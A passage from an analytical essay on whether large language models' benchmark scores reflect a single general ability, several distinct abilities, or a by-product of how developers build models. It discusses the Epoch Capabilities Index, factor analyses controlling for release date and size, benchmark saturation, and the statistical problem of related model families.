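The best argument for this view is that tests built by separate teams to measure different things rank models in nearly the same order. One team collects competition mathematics, another collects bugs from real software projects, and a third asks models to work out where a photograph was taken. A single number for each model predicts its scores with a typical error of about ten percentage points.

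Models that rank high on benchmarks in one subject also tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.73 overall. If skill in one category had little to do with skill in another, the correlation between categories would be close to zero.

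These medians allow a rough estimate of how closely the skills are related. Suppose every benchmark has the same loading λ on its category's skill, and the skills of any two categories correlate at φ. Two benchmarks in the same category then correlate at λ², and two in different categories correlate at λ²φ. Dividing the second by the first gives φ = 0.68 / 0.79, or about 0.86. Skills that correlate at 0.86 share about three quarters of their variance. The estimate may be too high, because a mixed category such as "other" lowers the same-category median.

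The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also cover varied subjects. A single factor explained 75% of the variance among its 156 models, with loadings of 0.94 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 0.93 on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), 0.87 on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and 0.86 on following precise instructions (IFBench). The two lowest loadings were 0.82 on a simulated customer-service task (τ-Bench) and 0.77 on very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Under the one-factor equation, even those two benchmarks should correlate at 0.82 × 0.77, or 0.63. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard Zhu also used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

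### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built a measure of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on the idea of one general ability. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that one number can describe a model to see how well the simplest possible method would work, though they do not believe it can do so fully.

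The index uses the two-parameter equation from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

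| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability scores are close to 145. It is less useful for much weaker models, which all score near 0%, and much stronger ones, which all score near 100%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

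Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They could still place all the models on one scale because many models had been tested on several benchmarks, and these models connect the benchmarks to one another.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1, and model B scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Solving the equation for *C* − *D* gives ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. This is about 2 for the easy benchmark and −1 for the hard one. B's capability *C* is the same in both cases, so the hard benchmark's difficulty *D* must be about 3 units higher.

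Suppose model A has taken only the easy benchmark and model C only the hard one, and each scored 50%. Each model's capability then equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took, so C is 3 units more capable than A, even though they have no test in common. The equation also predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark and C about 95% on the easy one.

This reasoning assumes that B is equally capable on both benchmarks. If the hard benchmark used pictures and B was unusually bad at reading them, the calculation would overstate that benchmark's difficulty and therefore C's capability. One unusual model matters little if many models were tested on both benchmarks, but often few were, especially when the benchmarks were released far apart in time. For the correlations above, Epoch AI left out some benchmarks so that every remaining pair shared at least five models. Anthropic has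 its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a third-party digest page titled *Epoch AI*.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes reveal little about capability. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not each model's developer, release date or training compute.

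Benchmark scores alone cannot determine the scale for capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Researchers therefore have to fix two values themselves. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

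A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 15°C isn't 50% hotter than 10°C. Epoch AI says that differences between scores are meaningful, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but which gains count as equal depends on the shape of the curve in the equation. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores as well as the curve did, so the data give little reason to prefer either resulting scale.

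### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues tested the equation by cross-validation. They fitted it to nine tenths of the scores, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every score. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance in the scores and were typically off by about ten percentage points.

That 86% overstates the case for a general ability, because some of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which can be predicted without knowing anything about the models. A stricter measure is how well the equation accounts for differences between models on the same benchmark. On that measure, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are also somewhat inflated, since they were calculated on the same scores used to fit the equation, but they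 still suggest that one number per model captures most of the differences between models.

A better check uses a test that was not part of the fit. METR's time horizon measures how long a software task, timed by how long it takes people, a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. We would expect this if each benchmark measures a general ability plus something specific to that benchmark, because combining many benchmarks averages out the specific parts. But the R² would also be high if capability and time horizon both rose steadily from one generation of models to the next.

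Another possible explanation for the agreement is that developers prepare their models for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and once from ten that none had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by only 0.12 units on average. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. Reported benchmarks therefore don't seem to inflate the estimates much, but the check cannot rule out that preparing for one benchmark also raises scores on similar ones that developers never report.

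Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern, which should not happen if models differ only in general ability and noise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, the test with photographs. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers specialise, and a separate Epoch AI analysis found a second component with a similar profile.

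*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also suggests that a single factor is not quite enough to describe benchmark scores. Its data cover 84 frontier models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When the researchers hid some of the scores and tried to recover them, two factors worked best. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. These results are compatible with one general ability plus a small second factor, but not with the first factor accounting for everything.

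Prediction is also harder beyond the range of models already tested. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 ways of estimating a model's benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. All of them relied on the new model resembling earlier ones, and did markedly worse on models stronger than those used to fit them. Ho and colleagues describe a related problem with the newest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the data how much better a model would have to be to do well, and their method probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

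### Ability or achievement

An earlier study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a similar factor among much smaller models. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed 85% of the models because many were near-copies of one another. The remaining 591 had a median size of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All the correlations between the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

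Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, but a model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit by adding a second factor for knowledge and reading tests and allowing for extra similarity between three pairs of tests. The general factor then accounted for about 66% of the variance, and its highest loading, 0.96, was on a set of mathematics questions.

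This is weaker evidence of agreement between unrelated tests than it appears. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, a single multiple-choice exam, so they shared a format and a group of authors. None tested spatial skills, and Ilić and Gignac concede that the narrow selection may have inflated the factor. The tests were also very reliable, partly because many had hundreds or thousands of questions, and this raised the correlations. The six tests with 52 questions or fewer had a lower average correlation of 0.63, which is still above the human figure.

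Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" because they were not sure whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. They used a definition of artificial intelligence that requires a system to solve *novel* problems. A model that has learned from a huge amount of text, including material much like the test questions, may be showing achievement instead, as a student does after years of studying a subject. They also noted that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make some mistakes that people of below-average ability would easily avoid.

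Existing benchmarks may not distinguish a general factor of achievement from a general factor of intelligence. In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman suggested a way to tell them apart. IBM had built Watson for that quiz, so he proposed that experts write a new set of intelligence tests for computers. In the harder version of his challenge, the programmers could not add data or algorithms to suit the tests.

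If there is a single ability, it should also have a cause that researchers can measure without benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which leaves most of the variance unexplained. Pretraining loss may be a better candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn much of their skill at science problems and coding, so it could explain only part of the factor.

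### What a new test should show

The one-ability view makes a stronger prediction about new tests than its rivals do. If a single ability accounts for most differences between models, a new test should rank them in roughly the usual order, even if its content is unusual. If the common factor is a by-product of how developers build models, rankings on a test unlike anything developers train for should match the usual order less closely. If models have several distinct abilities, the ranking should depend on which abilities the test requires.

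*Certifiable Evaluation* formalizes part of this reasoning. It assumes that each score depends on *r* underlying capabilities, weighted by what the task requires, plus noise. It proves that a benchmark with fewer than *r* tasks cannot give any useful guarantee about scores on an unseen task. A benchmark therefore needs at least five tasks if *r* is 5, but one task may be enough if *r* is 1.

All three views allow some positive correlation on a new test, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. The most informative test would therefore be unfamiliar and would compare models of about the same age. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close. Its researchers gave ten models, all released in 2025, three tests that psychologists normally use on people:

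- **Raven's matrices.** The model sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out which pattern completes it.
- **Spatial working memory.** The model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that it has reason to know are empty.
- **Wisconsin card sorting.** The model matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice from feedback when the rule changes.

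The researchers made text and image versions of each test. In the memory and card tests, they showed the models a full record of earlier moves, so the models did not have to remember them.

The models' average scores on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. This fits the prediction well, because a new test of the same general ability should have a correlation with it similar to the loadings in the 156-model analysis, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. With only ten models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

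Scores on one of the new tests, the image version of Raven's matrices, correlated at just 0.09 with the benchmark average. People average 81% on this test. The best model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B, got 49%, GPT-5 got 28%, and two Grok models got 10%, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Scores this close to chance are partly noise, which weakens any correlation, and the confidence interval around 0.09 extends to nearly 0.7.

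The matrices may measure a separate ability for abstract visual reasoning. The researchers favour this interpretation because matrix scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, a harder set of grid puzzles. But only six models had taken both tests, and the correlation depends heavily on one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2 while the other five scored less than 10%.

Poor vision can't be the whole explanation for the models' results on the matrices, because models that did well on one image test did not always do well on another. In the easy image version of the memory test, where the top score is 1, GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.03. Someone who believes in one general ability could still argue that some models could not see the matrices properly, as male marmosets could not tell red objects from green ones. The researchers did find that models often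 described shapes that weren't there.

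## The case that the factor is a by-product of how models are built

Scores on unrelated tests would also rise together if developers improved many separate abilities at the same time. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the "General Capability" dimension, contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each of a model's many abilities takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything, so every score goes up.

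Past AI systems include both narrow and general ones. AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Burnham points out that benchmark scores look much the same in either world, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose separate teams work on separate skills, and each skill improves by one point a year. Each model's score on a skill also has a random part with a standard deviation of one point, and the random parts of different skills are unrelated. Any two skills then correlate across models at

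correlation = *s*² / (*s*² + 1)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the models' release dates in years. If *s* is two years, every pair of skills correlates at 0.80, about as strongly as real benchmarks do. If *s* is six months, the correlation is 0.20. In this simple form, the contingent world therefore predicts that models of the same age should have almost no common factor.

### The component that separates Claude models from the rest

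Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. Zhu found a much higher share, 79%, on twelve benchmarks, perhaps because Epoch AI's collection is more varied and includes videos, computer use and a factory-building game. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

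The second component has positive weights on tests of long tasks that require tools, such as simulated office work (The Agent Company, 0.42) and operating a computer (OSUniverse, 0.37, and OSWorld, 0.35). It has negative weights on questions about videos (VideoMME, −0.35), a test of visual physics (VPCT, −0.28) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4, −0.26). This mixture puzzled Burnham until a colleague recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

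Missing scores make both components less certain. Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores. A filled-in score will tend to agree with the model's general standing, which strengthens the first component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its filled-in scores will also follow their profile, which strengthens the second. Random tables are a fair comparison only if the analyst deletes and refills scores in them too.

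However, the contrast does not depend entirely on filled-in scores. It also appears in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which uses a separate index for each subject and covers only Claude models with at least two benchmarks in each subject. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics indexes of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general index.

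Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If both subjects drew on only one ability, they should have improved together. However, a world with one dominant ability and some room for specialisation would also produce a small second component. Burnham suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, because a company that could raise every ability at once would have less reason to buy practice tasks for each industry. This evidence is not decisive either, since practice on those tasks may also help with others.

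### How tests can correlate without a general ability

In the contingent world, scores correlate because abilities improve over the same years. Psychologists have proposed other explanations for positive correlations among test scores (the "positive manifold") that assume neither a shared trend nor a general ability.

In Godfrey Thomson's sampling model, tests draw on overlapping random samples of many small, independent skills, or bonds. Every bond has the same chance of entering a test, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each with a variance of 1 across test-takers, and a test score is the sum of the skills that the test uses. If each test uses a random half of the skills, two tests will have about 250 in common:

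variance of each test = 500

covariance of two tests = 250

correlation = 250 / 500 = 0.5

None of these skills is general. With ten tests, only about one skill in a thousand would be in all of them by chance. Yet the first component of twelve such tests would explain 54% of the variance. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test would reproduce the correlations, so an analyst with enough test-takers would find one factor and no sign of the 1,000 skills.

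The correlation equals the fraction of skills each test uses, so AI benchmarks would have to draw on about 80% of a model's skills to correlate as strongly as they do. That share is high but perhaps not absurd for language models, because whether a question is about chemistry or code, the model has to parse the wording, follow the instructions, keep track of what it has read and write an answer in the required format. In principle, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only its intended skill. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* adds that such pure tests appear impossible to develop.

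Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, refines this idea. Each test draws on processes specific to its subject and on general executive processes, such as controlling attention. Many tests share the executive processes, so their scores correlate even though no single ability determines them.

In mutualism, abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as they develop. Suppose each of two abilities ends up equal to its own starting value plus a fraction *M* of the other's final level. If the starting values are independent and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 2*M* / (1 + *M*²), which is 0.8 when *M* is one half. In a language model, practice at coding might improve mathematical reasoning, which might in turn improve coding. Mutualism doesn't exactly fit either of Burnham's worlds, because it involves many abilities, but improving one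 also improves the others.

The general factor in the sampling model is a consequence of test scores rather than their cause, in the terms of *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It resembles a price index, which summarises prices without setting them.

### What AI models share by design

AI models also share influences that people taking an intelligence test do not. Their scores correlate with model size and release date, and Krakauer notes that developers train models on overlapping text and tune them with known benchmarks in mind.

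Some developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The new model can pick up many of the stronger model's skills at once, so its scores rise together on the tasks the stronger model does well.

Benchmark questions can end up in the training text too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites an analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. A developer that adds a large new collection of web pages might therefore raise its model's scores on a dozen public benchmarks without improving the abilities those benchmarks are supposed to measure.

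### What is left after removing release date

Researchers cannot easily measure how much text two models share or how hard a company worked on each benchmark. They do know when each model came out. To see how much of a correlation goes with release date, an analyst fits a trend line to each test, subtracts it from the scores and correlates what is left. The result is a partial correlation, and for two tests and a date *d* it equals

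partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*d* *r*₂*d*) / √((1 − *r*₁*d*²)(1 − *r*₂*d*²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and *r*₁*d* and *r*₂*d* are their correlations with date. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.82, and each correlates at 0.8 with release date. The partial correlation is (0.82 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.5, so a model that scores higher than its release date predicts on one test also tends to do so on the other.

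The partial correlation of 0.5 describes only the 36% of the original variation that remains after controlling for release date. Of the original correlation of 0.82, 0.64 is associated with release date and 0.18 is not. Controlling for date therefore lowers the correlation between the tests by about two fifths, but it lowers the variation they share by almost four fifths. The result also depends heavily on how strongly each test correlates with date. If both correlations were 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.65, and if both were 0.9, it would be 0.05.

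Krakauer removed the date trend from the scores of 19 models on five tests. Release date accounted for between 47% (on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test) of the variance in scores. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. With 22 models and four tests, the share fell from 93% to 81%.

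Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an average of 0.82 before the correction, but the 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight tests. A first component that explains 90% of the variance in five tests, with nearly equal weights, implies an average correlation of about 0.87. If release date accounts for about 60% of the variance in a typical test, it accounts for about 0.60 of that 0.87. That leaves 0.27, so roughly 30% of what the tests share is unrelated to release date.

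These results contradict the simplest version of the by-product explanation, in which models of the same age have almost no common factor. They are compatible with a more realistic version. Companies with more money and computing power can work on more abilities at once, and most companies release large and small models at the same time, so some models from the same month would still be better than others at everything.

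Zhu studied newer models and got a less certain answer. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor's scores. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ranges from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one row per base model, removing the trend lowered the share by 24 points from 90.2%. Parallel analysis of the adjusted scores in the main table still kept one factor.

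Zhu also tried to control for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Among the 58 models with known compute, controlling for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but controlling for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Although adding the second control can only remove more variance from each test, the first factor's share is relative to the other factors, so it can rise if the control weakens them more. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that controlling for compute restored the general factor.

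Release date is awkward to control for because it tracks real progress as well as anything else that changes over time. Scores would follow release date just as closely whether developers kept raising one general ability or separate teams raised a dozen different ones. Removing the date trend therefore shows that models of similar age still differ along one dimension, but it cannot show which of Burnham's worlds produced the trend.

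### Model size and the logistic scale

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) controlled for model size instead. The data covered 4,395 openly available models, from under 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. The 19 tasks came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and included detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each task's scores from model size. After the predictions were subtracted, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of total variance.

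Size is a fairly weak predictor of these scores, accounting for between 12% and 52% of the variance depending on the task. A parameter count also leaves out how long a developer trained the model and on what data, so a recent small model may outperform an older large one. Because size is such a crude measure, controlling for it would probably leave most of the correlation in place, whatever the cause of that correlation.

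Kearns draws the stronger conclusion, from another analysis, that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a proxy for size. A standard factor analysis of the raw scores produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models' positions on it tracked their size. When Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale and allowed size to influence the factors, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

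This comparison changes two things at once, and Kearns's own results show that size was not the one that mattered.

| Scores | Does the model include size? | Common variance explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Logistic scale | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logistic scale | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Converting the scores to the logistic scale splits the dominant factor, and adding model size changes almost nothing. Zhu chose a threshold for the date analysis after misreading the fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of size, and later acknowledged the error.

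A logistic scale stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. Kearns's version puts the bottom of the range at the score a model would get by guessing. Leaving out constants that do not affect correlations, it is

rescaled score = ln((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

On a task with two options, where guessing scores 50%, the rescaling counts a rise from 51% to 52% about nine times as much as a rise from 75% to 76%. But luck alone moves a guessing model's score by about three percentage points on a task with 250 questions, so the rescaling can turn small chance differences among weak models into large ones. This may partly explain why the factor splits.

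The split may also be shallower than the percentages suggest, because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, and correlated factors can share a general factor. All three main factors still track size, because the analysis models size as raising the factors and does not subtract its effect. In Zhu's data, a logistic scale had the opposite effect and increased the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Kearns's factor analysis therefore shows that the factor's dominance depends on the measurement scale, but gives little reason to think the factor is only size. The fall in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence of how much size explains.

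### The range of models and the ceiling of tests

Published studies disagree about the number of factors, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to their choice of tests and models. For example, *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses the same leaderboard as Kearns to compare MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The two tests correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

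Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, which raises both scores and so creates a positive correlation across the full set, much as differences between species can in pooled animal data. Selecting models with similar total scores can also mislead, because a model in that group that does better on one test has to do worse on another, even if the same ability helps with both.

The leaderboard as a whole was more stable than that one pair of tests. Sha and Zhao measured its effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For six tests, this ranges from 1, when one component has all the variance, to 6, when all the components have equal shares. It was 1.7 for the full set of models and ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups. Six equally variable tests would give 1.49 if every pair correlated at about 0.78, and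 2.20 if every pair correlated at about 0.59. The common dimension's strength varied by subgroup, but the six tests did not behave like six separate measures in any of the seven.

Tests also stop being informative once models have nearly solved them. According to Zhu, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks had reached this stage, called saturation. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that both scored at least 171 out of 180 and differed by a single answer.

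A difference that small could easily be luck. On 180 questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 95% has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. If the real differences between leading models have a standard deviation of one point, the test's reliability is 1 / (1 + 1.6²), or about 0.28. Two such tests would correlate at only about 0.25 even if the abilities they measure correlated at 0.9.

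Saturated tests can have the opposite effect in a table that covers many years. Old models fail them and new models pass, so each test mainly separates old models from new ones and correlates with every other test that does the same. Krakauer finds a weaker general factor among the newest models, which could be because the tests no longer distinguish between those models or because their abilities have really changed.

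### The missing control for model families

In Kearns's and Krakauer's analyses, between three quarters and four fifths of the average correlation remains after controlling for model size or release date, so neither fully explains the factor. Release date is still associated with most of the variation that the tests share in Krakauer's data. None of the studies properly accounts for models being related to one another, which is the larger gap in this research.

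Krakauer's 39 models came from seven organisations, and 29 of them from just three. Kearns's 4,395 models had only 64 distinct architectures, and many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of others. Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If Kearns's models were spread evenly over the 64 architectures and ρ were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 126 unrelated models. The value of ρ is invented and the formula strictly applies to averages, so 126 is only a rough estimate. That would still be enough models to detect a dominant factor, but small second and third factors would be much less certain.

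*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) gives some direct evidence about how training makes models alike. It trained 20 variants of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four separate sets of instructions and compared their results on 15,361 questions. Results from variants trained on the same set correlated more strongly than results from variants trained on different sets, but only by about 0.01. All 20 variants started from the same base model, so the experiment measures what the last stage of training adds and provides little evidence about the effect of sharing the earlier stages.

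Models from the same family may also share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, selected questions that a panel of models from five developers had answered incorrectly. Because this could also lower the scores of the panel models' relatives, the paper rescored each family on questions chosen without using that family's panel model. The panel's Grok model was not on the final leaderboard, so any effect on the Grok models there had to come from their resemblance to it. The paper advises readers to allow for this bias when they look at relatives' scores.

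Grouping models by family is a start, but analysts have to decide what counts as a family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as separate families, although the second is a fine-tuned version of the first. That is reasonable if fine-tuning changes how scores grow with model size, but it would ignore a very close relationship if the aim were to count independent cases.

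Linguists have the same problem with languages that descend from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a method that splits each language's traits into a part shared by its family and a part of its own, then estimates a correlation at each level. In one example, the estimated correlation at the level of individual languages was 0.50, but the credible interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98. After accounting for families, a linguist could hardly tell from the data whether the correlation was strongly positive or strongly negative.

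The same analysis of AI models would show whether a Claude model that beats other Claude models on one test also tends to beat them on the rest. It would separately show whether developers' model families differ along a single dimension, as they might if some companies had more resources. Krakauer, Zhu and Kearns do not report these two results separately. Zhu's table with one row per base model removes duplicate settings but still counts every Claude release as a separate case. With only seven organisations, a correlation between family averages would have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance. There are more models to compare within families, but they differ mostly in size and release date, so an analyst would have to control for both there too.

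## The case for several separate abilities

A general factor can explain most of the variance between models and still miss differences that matter when choosing one. Suppose models' scores on a coding benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the general factor explains 75% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the coding gap between two models with the same general score would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. A gap of that size is large enough to determine which model a software company should buy.

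Factor analysis can also miss an ability completely. The ADeLe Team, who developed the evaluation method of that name, point out that an ability explains no differences between models of a generation if all of them have it or all of them lack it. If all models could answer graduate physics questions and none could count the letters in a word, neither ability would show up as a factor.

The team thinks models can't both have only one to three abilities and be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look easier. But both can be true if all models are strong and weak at the same tasks, because a factor reflects only the differences between models.

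### Four descriptions of the same correlations

The number of factors in a published result depends partly on how the analyst chose to describe the data. Suppose many models take two maths tests and two coding tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.80, and tests of different subjects correlate at 0.48. Each of these descriptions reproduces all six correlations exactly:

| Description | Loadings | Share of total variance |
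|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast between subjects | 0.80 on every test; +0.40 for maths and −0.40 for coding | 64% and 16% |
| Two uncorrelated abilities | 0.85 on a test's own subject, 0.28 on the other | 40% and 40% |
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.60 | 0.89 on a test's own subject, 0 on the other | 80% together |
| A hierarchy | 0.69 on a general factor, 0.57 on a factor for the test's own subject | 48% general, 16% for each subject |

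When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. In the first row, two maths tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and a maths and a coding test correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. Rotation turns the first row into the second by mixing the two factors. For a maths test, the new loadings are (0.8 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.85 and (0.8 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.28. One analyst could report a dominant general factor while another reported two equal, unrelated abilities, and both solutions would fit the data equally well.

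The fourth description is close to the usual picture of human intelligence, in which *g* sits above broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, with narrower skills below them. In a hierarchy like this, models can have both a general factor and separate abilities. The general factor's share is 48% here, compared with 64% in the first row, because the first factor before rotation captures as much variance as it can, including some that belongs to single subjects.

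The choice of tests can also change the number of factors, even when the models and their abilities stay the same. With these four tests, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.76 and 0.84, so the Kaiser rule (keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1) gives one factor. If the analyst adds a third test of each subject with the same correlations, the two largest eigenvalues become 4.04 and 1.16, and the rule gives two factors.

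### From three factors to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, carried out the first factor analysis of language models' abilities. They used published results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The models are now very old, and include GPT-3 and several versions of it. Three factors together explained 82% of the variance:

- **Reasoning**, with high loadings on mathematics problems and pattern puzzles.
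- **Comprehension**, with high loadings on summarising articles and answering questions about a passage.
- **Core language modelling**, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text.

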